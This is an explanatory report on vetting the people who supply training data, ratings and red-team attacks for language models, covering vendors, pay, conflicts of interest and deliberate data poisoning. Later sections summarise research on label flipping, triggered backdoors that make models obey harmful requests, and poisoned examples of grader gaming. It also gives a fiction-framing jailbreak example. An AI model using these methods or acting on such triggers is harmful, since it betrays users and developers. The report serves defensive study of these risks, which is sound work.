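# Vetting human data contributors and red-teamers who may have conflicting incentives

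## Who supplies training data, feedback and adversarial tests

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, depend on people to shape what those models do. A model first learns to continue text from an enormous body of writing, and at that point it is a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook (Lambert, 2025; latest version September 2026), gives the example of a model prompted with half a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model names George W. Bush, then continues with scraps of web pages about gambling law and the calendar. The later stages that turn such a model into an assistant are called post-training. Much of their raw material comes from people, who write sample answers, rate the model's answers, set the rules for scoring it and try to make it misbehave.

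A contributor is anyone who supplies training examples, ratings or adversarial tests for a model, whether as an employee, a contractor or a volunteer. Vetting means checking who contributors are, whether their work is sound, and what they can access while doing it. Developers need to vet contributors because some may have reasons to serve someone else's interests, but this is hard because most contributors work for the developer only indirectly.

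### From the developer to the contributor and back

An order for training data usually starts with a contract between the developer and a data vendor, a company that recruits and manages contributors and sells their work. In Lambert's account of the process from the developer's side, the two companies agree on a long instruction document that sets priorities and covers awkward cases. For scarce skills such as mathematics and coding, the developer has to reserve people weeks ahead. Under a fairly small contract of about $500,000, data arrives in weekly batches over about six weeks. The developer expects to throw out a larger share of the early batches, uses them to correct the instructions, and hopes that the data is visibly improving the model by the fourth or fifth week.

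Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a feature for The Verge and New York Magazine, follows a former journalist, given the pseudonym Katya. A LinkedIn post from a company called Crossing Hurdles led her to Mercor, a San Francisco vendor whose clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. An AI interviewer questioned her on camera. To take the job, she had to sign a contract, undergo a background check and install monitoring software. Mercor then added her to a chat channel where hundreds of people were writing prompts, ideal answers and a checklist for each answer. A single task took several hours and then went to other workers for review. Katya never learned whose model she was training, because managers spoke only of "the client". Dzieza found that this secrecy is standard practice, and that contributors who do discover the client's name are not allowed to tell even their colleagues.

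Reviewers return the work to the vendor, which passes it to the developer for use in training. When the work consists of ratings, the newly trained model can then generate the answers that contributors compare in the next batch.

*Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva's 2026 report for the Dutch research centre SOMO, distinguishes two kinds of intermediary. Outsourcing firms typically employ or contract workers to serve a client, while crowdwork platforms have large pools of people who pick up work by the task or project. Silva counted at least 30 intermediaries serving Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, including 18 for Amazon alone, but the count rests on public documents and probably misses some. Silva also cites a business database that lists almost 500 companies in the trade. Some work passes through more than one intermediary, and vendors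 such as Appen and Clickworker connect to UHRS, a task platform hosted by Microsoft. According to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026), most data workers reach their tasks through platforms of this sort, as independent providers.

Anthropic's disclosures show a growing distance between the company and its data workers. In 2022 its researchers recruited raters themselves on two open marketplaces, Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Upwork. For Claude 3, in 2024, the company reported that several data work platforms were "responsible for engaging and managing data workers" on its projects (quoted in *Decoding Alignment*, 2025). A developer that hires through contractors may still be able to see the work, though. Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, interviewed a Kenyan woman who worked on Meta's AI products for the outsourcing firm Sama. She did the work in Meta's software, and only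 the attendance system belonged to Sama.

### Four kinds of contribution

A written demonstration is a prompt paired with the answer a good assistant would give. A tax accountant might write a freelancer's question about deducting a home office, then answer it as she would for a client. The developer uses the pair for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the model more likely to produce that answer. Developers sometimes also ask for a "reasoning trace", in which the contributor writes out every step towards the answer as if a chatbot were thinking to itself. People write less of this material than they used to. Lambert judges that model-generated answers have largely replaced human-written ones, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems, while people still supply prompts and difficult tasks.

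A preference label is a contributor's choice of the better of two model answers. For example, a contributor might choose between a blunt reply and a warm one to someone panicking about a presentation. Models can also produce these labels, and academic work finds that the results compare well with those from people, but according to Lambert, the leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

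Reinforcement learning uses practice tasks and grading rules. A model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this field for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, describe a task in which the model must find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates on a simulated copy of Airbnb, and a program checks the result. No program can check a legal memo that way, so a contributor writes a rubric that lists the criteria for a good memo, and another model uses it to score the attempt. Vendors often want "stumpers", the contributors' term for tasks that the current model fails.

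Most tasks cost the developer between $200 and $2,000, and training runs the model through each of them many times. Several interviewees wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, because a model can't learn from a task it always fails. Each attempt also gives the model a chance to exploit any loophole in the grader, and interviewees said they cared most about resistance to such gaming. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, counted more than 35 companies selling practice environments, some of which hire overseas developers to copy websites for about $20,000 each.

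The fourth kind comes from red-teamers, people who attack a model with permission in order to find its failures. For example, a red-teamer might ask for instructions for making a weapon and be refused, then ask for a thriller scene in which a character explains the method, and the model complies. Her report contains the exact prompts, the answer and a judgement of how serious the failure is. The developer can use it to build new training examples, add a filter or hold back the release. Some red-teamers are specialists, but Anthropic's Claude 3 statement lists both adversarial testing and preference labelling among the jobs that workers on its data platforms do.

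| Contribution | What the person can change | What the person can see | What the person can withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written demonstration | Facts, wording and habits that the model copies directly | The prompt and the developer's writing instructions | Effort; a better answer; the fact that a chatbot wrote the text |
| Preference label | Which of two answers training favours | Answers from a model that may be unreleased; the rating guidelines | The real reason for the choice |
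| Grading rule or practice task | What counts as success on every attempt | Which skills the developer is buying and where its model fails | A known loophole in the grader |
| Red-team attack | Which failures the developer learns about and can repair | Methods that work against the model; the harmful output itself | The attack |

### How preference labels become behaviour

A model learns from demonstrations by imitating them, but preference labels affect its behaviour less directly. The older and better-known method for training on these labels is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

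The developer first uses the labels to train a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. The standard assumption, set out in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

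P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. Training then adjusts the scores to make contributors' actual choices more probable, with larger adjustments for less expected choices. A label for B narrows the gap between the scores with a strength of 0.73, nearly three times the 0.27 with which a label for A widens it. The adjustment is the same whether or not the contributor chose honestly.

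In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The developer subtracts a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point. Without it, the model tends to find answers that score well but serve the user badly, since the score only approximates what people want. The reward model also scores answers that no contributor has read, so a preference in the labels, such as for long answers, can spread to subjects the labels didn't cover.

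Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses the same labels and the same formula without a separate reward model. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the starting model. For each answer in a labelled pair, the training program divides the current model's probability of producing that answer by the frozen copy's. The logarithm of that ratio, multiplied by a constant, replaces the reward model's score. Training then widens the gap between the chosen answer's score and the rejected one's. DPO is simpler to run, but the labels change the language model directly, and the developer has no reward model to test first.

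Neither method has a term for who made each choice. Unless the developer keeps that information somewhere else, training treats a million labels from thousands of people as if they came from one person who is sometimes inconsistent.

### How many people, and what they earn

Nobody has a reliable count of contributors. A Mercor spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the United States. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, has since told Fast Company that its network exceeds 100,000 people, and the same magazine puts Surge AI's gig workers in the hundreds of thousands (both figures relayed in Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, 2026). Scale AI, another large vendor, claims more than 700,000 graduates, according to Dzieza. These figures should not be added together, because they mix people who have registered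 with people who are working, and many contributors appear on several lists. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler, for example, writes in an essay excerpted by Longreads that she went through seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026.

Estimates of the money involved are also uncertain. Arends cites a forecast that the data annotation and labelling market will grow from $1.2 billion in 2024 to $10.2 billion in 2034. But according to Dagens PS, the annualized gross revenue of Mercor alone passed $2 billion in June 2026, so the forecast either covers a narrower market or is already out of date.

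Pay varies widely. The Sama worker in Nairobi earned about $230 a month before tax, or roughly $1.30 an hour if she worked 22 eight-hour shifts. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Medellín who works for five platforms, told the news agency AFP that she makes 5 to 25 US cents per task (reproduced in Casilli, 2025, *New Report by AFP*). American contributors can also earn little. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (Communications Workers of America, 2025) surveyed 160 US data workers and found a median of $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. The union's Alphabet branch ran the survey with the advocacy group TechEquity. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time. The sample is small and a union gathered it, but much better-paid people at Mercor described similar waiting to Dzieza.

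Contributors with credentials are paid more. Mercor offered up to $45 an hour for a job it advertised as video editing, up to $150 for poets and up to $250 for dermatologists, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Job Seekers Find a New Source of Income* (2026). Mercor says it pays an average of $111 an hour, compared with $31 across the trade, though it has an interest in that comparison. A few specialists make $1,000 an hour, according to the headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026). Skill explains only part of the variation in pay. On 4 December 2026, Surge AI was offering $300 an hour for work in law, medicine and finance, while a vendor called Volga Partners was offering $24, according to a comparison of roles open to US residents in AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's daily tally of advertised pay.

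Pay can also fall while the work stays the same. In November 2025, Mercor ended a project for Meta in which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for $21 an hour. They soon received an email inviting them to a new project at $16 an hour. Those who joined told Dzieza it was the same job.

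## What it means for a contributor's incentives to be split

Economists use the term principal–agent problem for cases where one party (the agent) works on behalf of another (the principal) and knows more than the principal about how well it is doing the work. For example, a homeowner can see the finished roof, but only the roofer knows whether there is a waterproof layer under the tiles. The roofer can save an afternoon by skipping that layer, and the homeowner won't find out until the first heavy rain.

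Developers and contributors are in much the same position. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a contributor who sometimes compares two answers carefully and otherwise picks one at random. The developer cannot observe how often the contributor does each. Suppose that 70% of careful people would prefer answer A. A contributor who pays attention 60% of the time will choose A 62% of the time (0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 50%). The developer would struggle to detect that gap in a small sample even if it knew the 70% figure, which it usually doesn't, because people can reasonably prefer different answers.

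Nobody can trace a poor result to one contributor by looking at the finished model either, because its training mixes many people's work with machine-made data. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes current practice as relying on an honour code or on cumbersome expert checks.

A contributor has split incentives when what benefits them, or someone they serve, differs from what the developer needs. A contributor can be in this situation without having done anything wrong. Taken literally, this definition covers almost everyone who works for money, since most people would accept the same pay for less effort. It also covers the data vendor, which wants the developer to accept each batch whether or not it improves the model. So the source of the split matters, as does how much someone stands to gain by acting on it.

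### Where the split comes from

A contributor's incentives can be split when a person or organisation other than the developer can reward or punish them for how they do the work. This outside party might be an employer, a rival AI company or a government. For example, a physician who consults for a drug company is in this position when she rates a model's answers about that company's drug. The outside party may want the contributor to favour certain answers, share information about an unreleased model or, in the case of a red-teamer, keep quiet about a weakness it hopes to exploit.

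Other splits come from the contributor's private interest. Pay per task rewards speed, which led to Scale AI's trouble with spam, and someone whose profession is under threat may not want the model to learn their work. These interests can affect the data differently. In the model of preference labelling described above, Liu and colleagues assume that contributors label at random to save effort, which weakens the signal without favouring either answer. They contrast this with a model by Hao and Duan (2024), in which contributors deliberately misreport their preferences to pull the result towards their own interests.

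The third source is conviction, since some contributors want an outcome for its own sake. For example, artists testing OpenAI's video generator Sora leaked access to it in protest. A contributor might also rate political answers by which side they help. The sources can overlap, since a government can recruit people who already believe in its cause.

### Conflict of interest, disloyalty and incompetence

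Suppose the physician chooses an answer that recommends her client's drug over an equally effective, cheaper one. If she does it to please the client, she is being disloyal to the developer. If she would have chosen that answer anyway, she has only a conflict of interest, though years of consulting may have shaped her judgement without her noticing. A colleague with no ties to the industry might choose the same answer because he misremembers a clinical trial, in which case he is incompetent on that question. The label has the same effect on the model in all three cases.

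Conflicts of interest, disloyalty and incompetence each require different evidence and a different response. The developer can find out about a conflict of interest before work starts by asking about jobs, clients and shareholdings, and can then give the physician questions about other drugs. Disloyalty is a choice, so the developer has to look for it in conduct, such as a run of labels that favour one company's products from someone whose other work is careful. Tests can reveal incompetence, and training or a change of task may fix it.

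A developer that treats every conflict of interest as disloyalty will turn away many of the specialists it most needs, because people who know a field well usually have ties to it. If the problem is incompetence, threats won't help. Liu and colleagues assume that contributors mean no harm, and list exhaustion and lack of expertise among the common reasons for bad labels. Exhaustion is a borderline case, because a tired person who misreads an answer has made a mistake, while one who guesses to finish sooner is acting on a private interest.

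### When deviating pays

The economist Gary Becker argued that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from other uses of their time. In the account Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, gives, offenders differ from everyone else in their costs and benefits, and need not differ in their basic motives. The same reasoning gives a rough test for contributors. Let g be the gain from deviating, L the loss if caught and p the chance of being caught. Someone who escapes keeps g, and someone who is caught ends up with g − L. On average, deviating is worth:

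(1 − p) × g + p × (g − L) = g − p × L

So deviating does not pay when p × L exceeds g.

Suppose a contributor who is caught loses $2,000, about a month's income for the median worker in the American union survey. A contributor who could gain $500 by deviating will be deterred only if the chance of being caught is above 25%. If a rival offers $20,000 for a set of unreleased prompts, even the certainty of being caught won't deter the contributor, who would still come out $18,000 ahead.

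This assumes that a contributor who is caught keeps the gain. If the vendor can take it back, deviating pays only when (1 − p) × g exceeds p × L, and the thresholds fall to 20% for the $500 gain and about 91% for the $20,000 one. A vendor can refuse to pay for faked tasks, but it can't take back a bribe that someone else paid.

Larger contractual penalties deter contributors only up to a point. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. Similarly, a million-dollar penalty in a confidentiality agreement adds little deterrence for a contributor with $5,000 in savings. Much of what a contributor can lose is future work, so low pay also weakens deterrence. Mercor's pay cut on the Meta project, for example, reduced what a dismissed contributor would lose. People registered on several platforms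 lose even less because they can move to another one. But dollar amounts can be a misleading measure of how much a loss matters to someone. Losing $230 a month may be a disaster for a worker in Nairobi with no other job, while a lawyer might easily absorb a $2,000 loss.

In the formula, doubling the chance of being caught has the same effect as doubling the penalty, but research on crime suggests that people don't respond that way. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the research arm of the US Justice Department, concludes that the chance of being caught deters far more than the severity of the punishment, partly because offenders know little about the penalties. The summary draws on a review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, who has since narrowed the claim in *Deterrence*, arguing that the deterrent is specifically the certainty of apprehension. This research is about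 crime and prisons, so applying it to data work is a guess, though a plausible one. A contributor who has never heard of anyone being caught will probably put p near zero, whatever penalty the contract sets.

Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, adds three complications that matter for data work:

- Repetition raises the risk. If each offence has a 5% chance of detection, someone who fakes 20 tasks has a 64% chance of being caught at least once, while someone who steals one document faces only the original 5%. Offenders therefore have a reason to prefer rare, large offences. That makes spam easier to deter than theft.
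- Penalties need to grow with the offence. Stigler remarks that a thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars might as well take $5,000. A vendor that bans people for life over one chatbot-written answer has used up its heaviest penalty on a minor offence.
- Punishing innocent people weakens deterrence. If honest contributors also face a chance q of losing their accounts, the condition becomes (p − q) × L > g. With q at 10%, the vendor must catch more than 35% of offenders, instead of 25%, to deter the $500 deviation.

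The calculation works best for private interests, where the gain and the loss are both in dollars. Another party the contributor answers to may pay more than L or make its own threats, and people acting from conviction may willingly accept the loss.

### When a rival buys into the vendor

In June 2025 Meta took a 49% stake in Scale AI, which also worked for Meta's competitors, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Google was Scale's largest customer. It accounted for about $150 million of Scale's $870 million revenue in 2024 and had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025. Within days, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Google planned to leave, Microsoft was backing away, and Elon Musk's xAI wanted to get out (*Exclusive-Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say*, 2025).

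These customers often gave Scale proprietary data and prototype products for its workers to label. They worried that a competitor could now learn what they were researching and planning to build. Scale said it was committed to protecting customer data, and neither Reuters nor Bloomberg reported that Scale had passed anything to Meta. Google was reacting to a conflict of interest before there was any evidence of disloyalty.

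OpenAI's departure is weaker evidence. Just after the deal, its finance chief said it would keep working with Scale, and days later a spokesperson confirmed that it was phasing Scale out. But *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (Metz, 2025) also reports that, according to the spokesperson, OpenAI had begun winding down the work before Meta's investment, because it needed more specialised expertise than Scale could offer.

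The split here came from a change in the ownership of Scale, the vendor. The deal did not change the task, pay or opinions of a contributor rating answers from Google's Gemini, so a background check on her would not have found the conflict. Vetting has to cover vendors as well as people, and a vendor that passed at the start of a contract may not pass a year later.

### When the work itself goes against the contributor

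Many professionals now train systems that may replace them. Katie Williams, a video editor who had captioned and rated clips for Mercor for six months, told The Wall Street Journal she joked with friends about training AI to take her job. Peter Valdes-Dapena, a car journalist who lost his job in 2024, critiques AI-written news articles. He did not think the technology would stop if he quit, according to the same report, which Tangermann cites in *Tech Startup Hiring Desperate Unemployed People to Teach AI*.

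Valdes-Dapena's reasoning explains why this conflict may lead to less sabotage than one might expect. Suppose that 1,000 video editors train a model, and that if all of them did bad work, each would keep $10,000 of income that automation would otherwise take. If their contributions count equally, one editor acting alone preserves about $10 of her own income. If being caught would cost her $2,000, a 0.5% chance of it is enough to deter her. The temptation grows if contributors organise, or if a skill is so rare that a handful of people supply all its training data. The misconduct that Mercor's spokeswoman described to the Journal was that some contractors had used AI to rate AI answers, which saves effort but doesn't protect anyone's profession.

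In other cases, the developer's own request creates the split. In January 2026, WIRED's *OpenAI Is Asking Contractors to Upload Work From Past Jobs* described a project, run with the vendor Handshake AI, that collected real work from contractors' current and previous jobs so that OpenAI could compare its models with people on the same tasks. The project asked for actual files, such as spreadsheets, presentations and code repositories, each with the manager's or client's original instruction. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, the project preferred complex work that had taken a long time.

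OpenAI told contractors to remove personal and confidential information and pointed them to a ChatGPT tool called "Superstar Scrubbing", but each contractor still had to judge what counted as a former employer's secret. eWeek's *Inside OpenAI's New Experiment* relays a warning from Evan Brown, an intellectual property lawyer, about this reliance on contractors. The employer also has a legitimate claim on the contractor's loyalty. A contractor who hands over a detailed strategy document may be giving the developer what it asked for while breaking a promise to the company that paid for the document, whereas removing everything sensitive keeps the promise but makes the example less useful. A developer that looks only for disloyalty to itself will miss the contractor who shares too much, whose file may expose the developer to a legal claim.

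FrontierMath is harder to classify because many of its contributors did not know that OpenAI was paying for the work, so they lacked the information they needed to notice a conflict. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models, launched by Epoch AI in November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. One contributor wrote on the forum LessWrong, in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that Epoch AI had the mathematicians sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to email about the problems.

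OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems. It owned them and could see the solutions, except for 50 solutions that Epoch AI was to withhold, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. The public learned of OpenAI's support on 20 December 2024, the day the company announced its o3 model. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied to the LessWrong post that the contract had prevented the group from naming its funder, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. According to Epoch AI's own statement, the contract did allow it to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, but it told only some of them.

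Several people who replied to the post thought the verbal promise was irrelevant, because a developer that can test every experimental version of a model on hard problems can use the scores to decide what to try next without ever training on the answers. One person suggested that some mathematicians had probably taken part to give the world early warning of dangerous abilities, and had instead helped speed up their development. Others thought the benefit of informing the public outweighed this harm.

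Contributors who would have refused on those grounds had incentives split by conviction from the start, even though they couldn't act on a conflict they didn't know about. Epoch AI has since promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part. When a vendor keeps the client's name from contributors, as Mercor did with Katya, they can't declare a conflict with that client, and the developer loses its simplest check.

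### Foreign vendors and the value of a reputation

People in national security worry most about contributors who also answer to a government. Hovde (2025) takes a fairly permissive view in *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*, a paper from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Hovde argues that foreign vendors are healthy for the American market on two conditions. Their interest in good data and a good reputation must outweigh any pressure from their governments to supply untrustworthy data, and the United States must not come to depend on a foreign supplier for a critical kind of data. Hovde favors openness on the grounds that American developers need data from many places, and that Indian vendors, for example, are likely to adopt better security if their main customers are American rather than Chinese.

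The first condition applies the deterrence formula to a company. A vendor caught poisoning data would lose its customers, so L is large. Google's reaction to the Meta deal supports this, since it moved to withdraw its business over a conflict of interest alone. But that deal was public. If a government secretly instructed a vendor to poison data, the customer would have to find the evidence in the data itself. Going by the model of preference labelling, subtle changes there are hard to see, so p, the chance of being caught, may be very low in the cases that matter most.

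The gain can also be larger than a reputation is worth. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale, more than 16 times the vendor's 2024 revenue. Scale's investors and many of its staff stood to benefit from the deal, even if customers left. A state with strategic reasons to influence a vendor could make a similar offer or threaten the vendor. Hovde reports that the Chinese government helps data companies with low-interest loans and cheap office space, and that Chinese AI companies can face rules requiring them to use data processed in mainland China. A government that controls a vendor's credit and part of its market can punish it for refusing. If refusal would cost the vendor t, concern for its reputation is enough to make it refuse only when the expected loss from exposure, p × L, exceeds the gain plus that cost, g + t. Suppose exposure is 10% likely and would cost a vendor $50 million. Its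 expected loss is $5 million, so the threat of withdrawing a $10 million loan would make it comply.

Hovde relies on reputation in some cases, but in others she wants the US government to use its powers over technology supply chains against vendors under a competitor's control, especially those supplying data for critical infrastructure or national security. She also wants more foreign investors in American data companies to have to report their deals. These measures cover the clearest cases but help less with vendors whose nationality is a poor guide to who does the work. Sapien, one of Hovde's examples, began in Canada and has its headquarters in San Francisco, but employs labellers around the world, particularly in China. A government could pressure a labeller in its country without the company knowing. The labeller has far less to lose than the company, and the company's reputation gives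 them little reason to refuse.

The condition about dependence is easier to check. Google had been spreading its work across vendors for more than a year before the Meta deal, and two of Reuters' sources said the structure of its contracts would let it leave Scale quickly. A developer can find out in advance whether it could leave a vendor as quickly by counting the other vendors that supply each kind of data and asking how long a replacement would take.

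## Deliberate adversaries and how much damage they can do

A deliberate adversary is a contributor who intends to damage, subvert or steal from the model or its developer. The definition depends on intent because a single bad label looks the same whether it is a mistake or sabotage. Over many labels, though, a saboteur can choose which ones to get wrong, while a tired contributor's mistakes are more or less random.

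*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on protecting AI systems from hidden tampering, distinguishes sabotage from subversion. Sabotage makes a model worse at its work, which developers can usually detect with ordinary performance tests. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker. The easiest kind of subversion to find is a general bias, such as favouring one government, because testers can reveal it by asking enough political questions. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, a coding model might write sound software for everyone except users whose files suggest that they work for the US government. The most serious kind is a model that works for the attacker in every situation, without needing a trigger. A contributor would attempt any of these by poisoning, which means adding data to a training set to change the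 resulting model's behaviour.

### What an adversary can control

The weakest adversary controls only labels. If a rater receives a prompt and two finished answers, the most harm they can do is choose the wrong one. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) argues that such label flipping is the most realistic threat to preference data.

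A contributor who also writes the prompts has more influence, because a prompt can steer the model towards the answer the contributor wants to reward. People who chat with a model and rate its replies have this influence, as do ordinary users who click a thumbs-up button. Someone who writes demonstrations also controls the answer, and can put both a trigger and the behaviour it should set off in the same example.

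The strongest adversary also knows or controls the rules the developer uses to filter data. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an attacker with internal access can study the filters and write data designed to pass them. Few contributors have that access, but a reviewer at a data vendor or an engineer who maintains the filters might.

### Flipping labels

Random errors in preference labels do little harm. If 5% of labels get reversed at random, an answer that 70% of people prefer wins 68% of the time (0.95 × 70% + 0.05 × 30%), so the model still learns that it is better.

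In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how much more damage an attacker can do by choosing which labels to reverse rather than reversing them at random. They trained small reward models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on about 102,000 preference pairs, then reversed some of the labels and trained again. In one version, they picked the pairs at random. In another, they examined the internal activity of a trained reward model and picked the pairs that had taught it most about safety. The table gives the smaller model's scores, out of 100, on a standard test of whether a reward model ranks the better answer higher.

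| Labels reversed | Safety, random pairs | Safety, chosen pairs | General chat, random pairs | General chat, chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 92.3 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| 0.5% | 93.2 | 83.1 | 91.9 | 89.1 |
| 1% | 91.9 | 79.7 | 89.9 | 89.1 |
| 2.5% | 92.0 | 78.1 | 88.3 | 87.7 |
| 5% | 92.8 | 71.8 | 84.1 | 91.3 |

Reversing about 510 well-chosen labels, half a percent of the dataset, lowered the smaller model's safety score by nine points and the larger one's by eight, while reversing 5,100 random labels lowered them by at most one point. The well-chosen reversals barely changed the chat score, so a developer that tested only general quality would have missed the attack, though one that tested safety separately would probably have noticed a nine-point drop. Shi and colleagues measured only the reward models, so it is unclear how much of the damage would reach a chatbot trained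 with those models.

Earlier work suggested that a small share of bad data could be enough to corrupt a model. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) poisoned the human feedback used to train a reward model. This created a backdoor, a trigger that made the finished model comply with harmful requests. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) put the share needed at about 0.5% of the preference data for models trained with DPO.

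Kusaka and colleagues looked for ways to get the same effect by flipping fewer labels. When a reward model describes each answer by a few thousand features but is trained on 160,000 labels, many different sets of labels produce the same model. An attacker who knows the features can search for the set that requires the fewest flips. The researchers started with an existing attack that flips 5% of labels to make a model long-winded. Their search removed 20% to 30% of the flips on a dataset of 160,800 pairs and 8% to 13% on one of 73,907. It removed none on a dataset of 3,820 pairs, which had fewer pairs than the model had features.

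The attack that used fewer flips was sometimes weaker. On the largest dataset, the original attack made one model's answers 108% longer and the attack with fewer flips made them 87% longer, while for another model the increase fell from 55% to 27%. Even the version with the fewest flips needed about 5,600. The method also assumes that the attacker has the whole labelled dataset and knows how the reward model works, which would not be true of an ordinary contributor.

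Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied a simplified form of DPO in which each answer has a fixed list of features and the model learns only how much weight to give each feature. Here, reversing a label pushes training by a fixed amount in a fixed direction, whatever the model has learned so far. The attacker therefore needs a set of pushes that add up to the desired change, much like choosing coins to make an exact sum. To hit the target exactly, the attacker needs at least this many flips:

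number of flips ≥ G / (2β)

G measures how strongly the clean data pulls the model away from the attacker's target, and β is the constant that DPO multiplies its log ratios by. If G is 40 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 200 flips.

By the same analysis, a dataset is safe from small attacks if each pair has little influence and the pairs push in different directions, because no small set of flips can then add up to a large change. The tests on real preference data were tiny, with 7 flips among 50 pairs and 10 among 401, and the researchers chose targets they knew some set of flips could reach. So the experiments show that an attacker can efficiently find the right flips when they exist, but not how often real datasets contain them.

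### Writing the poison

An attacker who can't control the answers can make up for it by controlling the prompts. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 rated answers, 10% of them poisoned. When the researchers could insert false answers directly, the trained model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and repeated it in 93% of open-ended ones. Its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%.

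They then limited the attacker to writing prompts and voting on the replies, as an ordinary user can. The attacker could still make the model assert invented facts, spread fake financial news and write insecure code. This is worrying because many people assume that preference training changes a model's manner but not its knowledge. But 10% is a large share, and a user of a popular chatbot would be competing with many other voters, so the experiment is better evidence of what votes can change than of how many it would take.

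The number of poisoned documents an attacker needs may depend less on the size of the dataset than one would expect. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text, intended to make the model produce gibberish whenever a trigger appeared in its input. A hundred documents failed, but 250 worked at every model size, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. If success had depended on the share of poisoned data, the largest models should have been much harder to attack than the smallest, because they trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

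That experiment concerned the kind of text that developers collect from the web, but another in the same paper is closer to a contributor's work. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model on demonstrations, some of which taught it to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on whether a given number of poisoned ones succeeded. The result was the same for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Without the trigger, the poisoned models behaved normally and kept their general abilities.

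These backdoors may not last. In a separate test, further training on clean data slowly weakened one, and the researchers did not check whether any would survive the full post-training of a commercial model. The web-text result is therefore limited evidence about finished products. This limitation may matter less for contributors, whose data enters later, when less training remains.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

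In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where mixing a bad batch of data with plenty of good data did harm. They told a model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael, which produced 5,000 examples with no German words. A second copy of the model, trained on those examples alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists, written for other users by the model without the German instruction. After training on the mixture, the model gave German answers to 72% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael and to none that didn't.

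Extra training time does not explain the change. Training for just as long on the poisoned examples alone produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned examples produced at most 4%. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect peaked at 59% when 30% of them were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were.

Their proposed explanation is that the model can't tell whether the name Michael or the number task should trigger the German habit, because the two always appear together in the poisoned data. Training tends to link the habit to the task, so the habit doesn't show up in ordinary conversation. Clean examples, which have the task without the name or the German, rule out that link and leave the name as the trigger.

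The effect also appears outside number lists. Clarke and colleagues trained a model to use outdated bird names whenever the user was Michael. Adding 20,000 examples with modern names raised the share of answers to Michael that sounded 19th-century from 8% to 72%. In the experiment closest to a safety failure, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming its grader under an instruction to care only about passing. Mixing in ordinary answers raised the rate of misaligned replies to unrelated questions from 6.7% to 15.7% when that instruction was present, but did not raise it when the instruction was absent.

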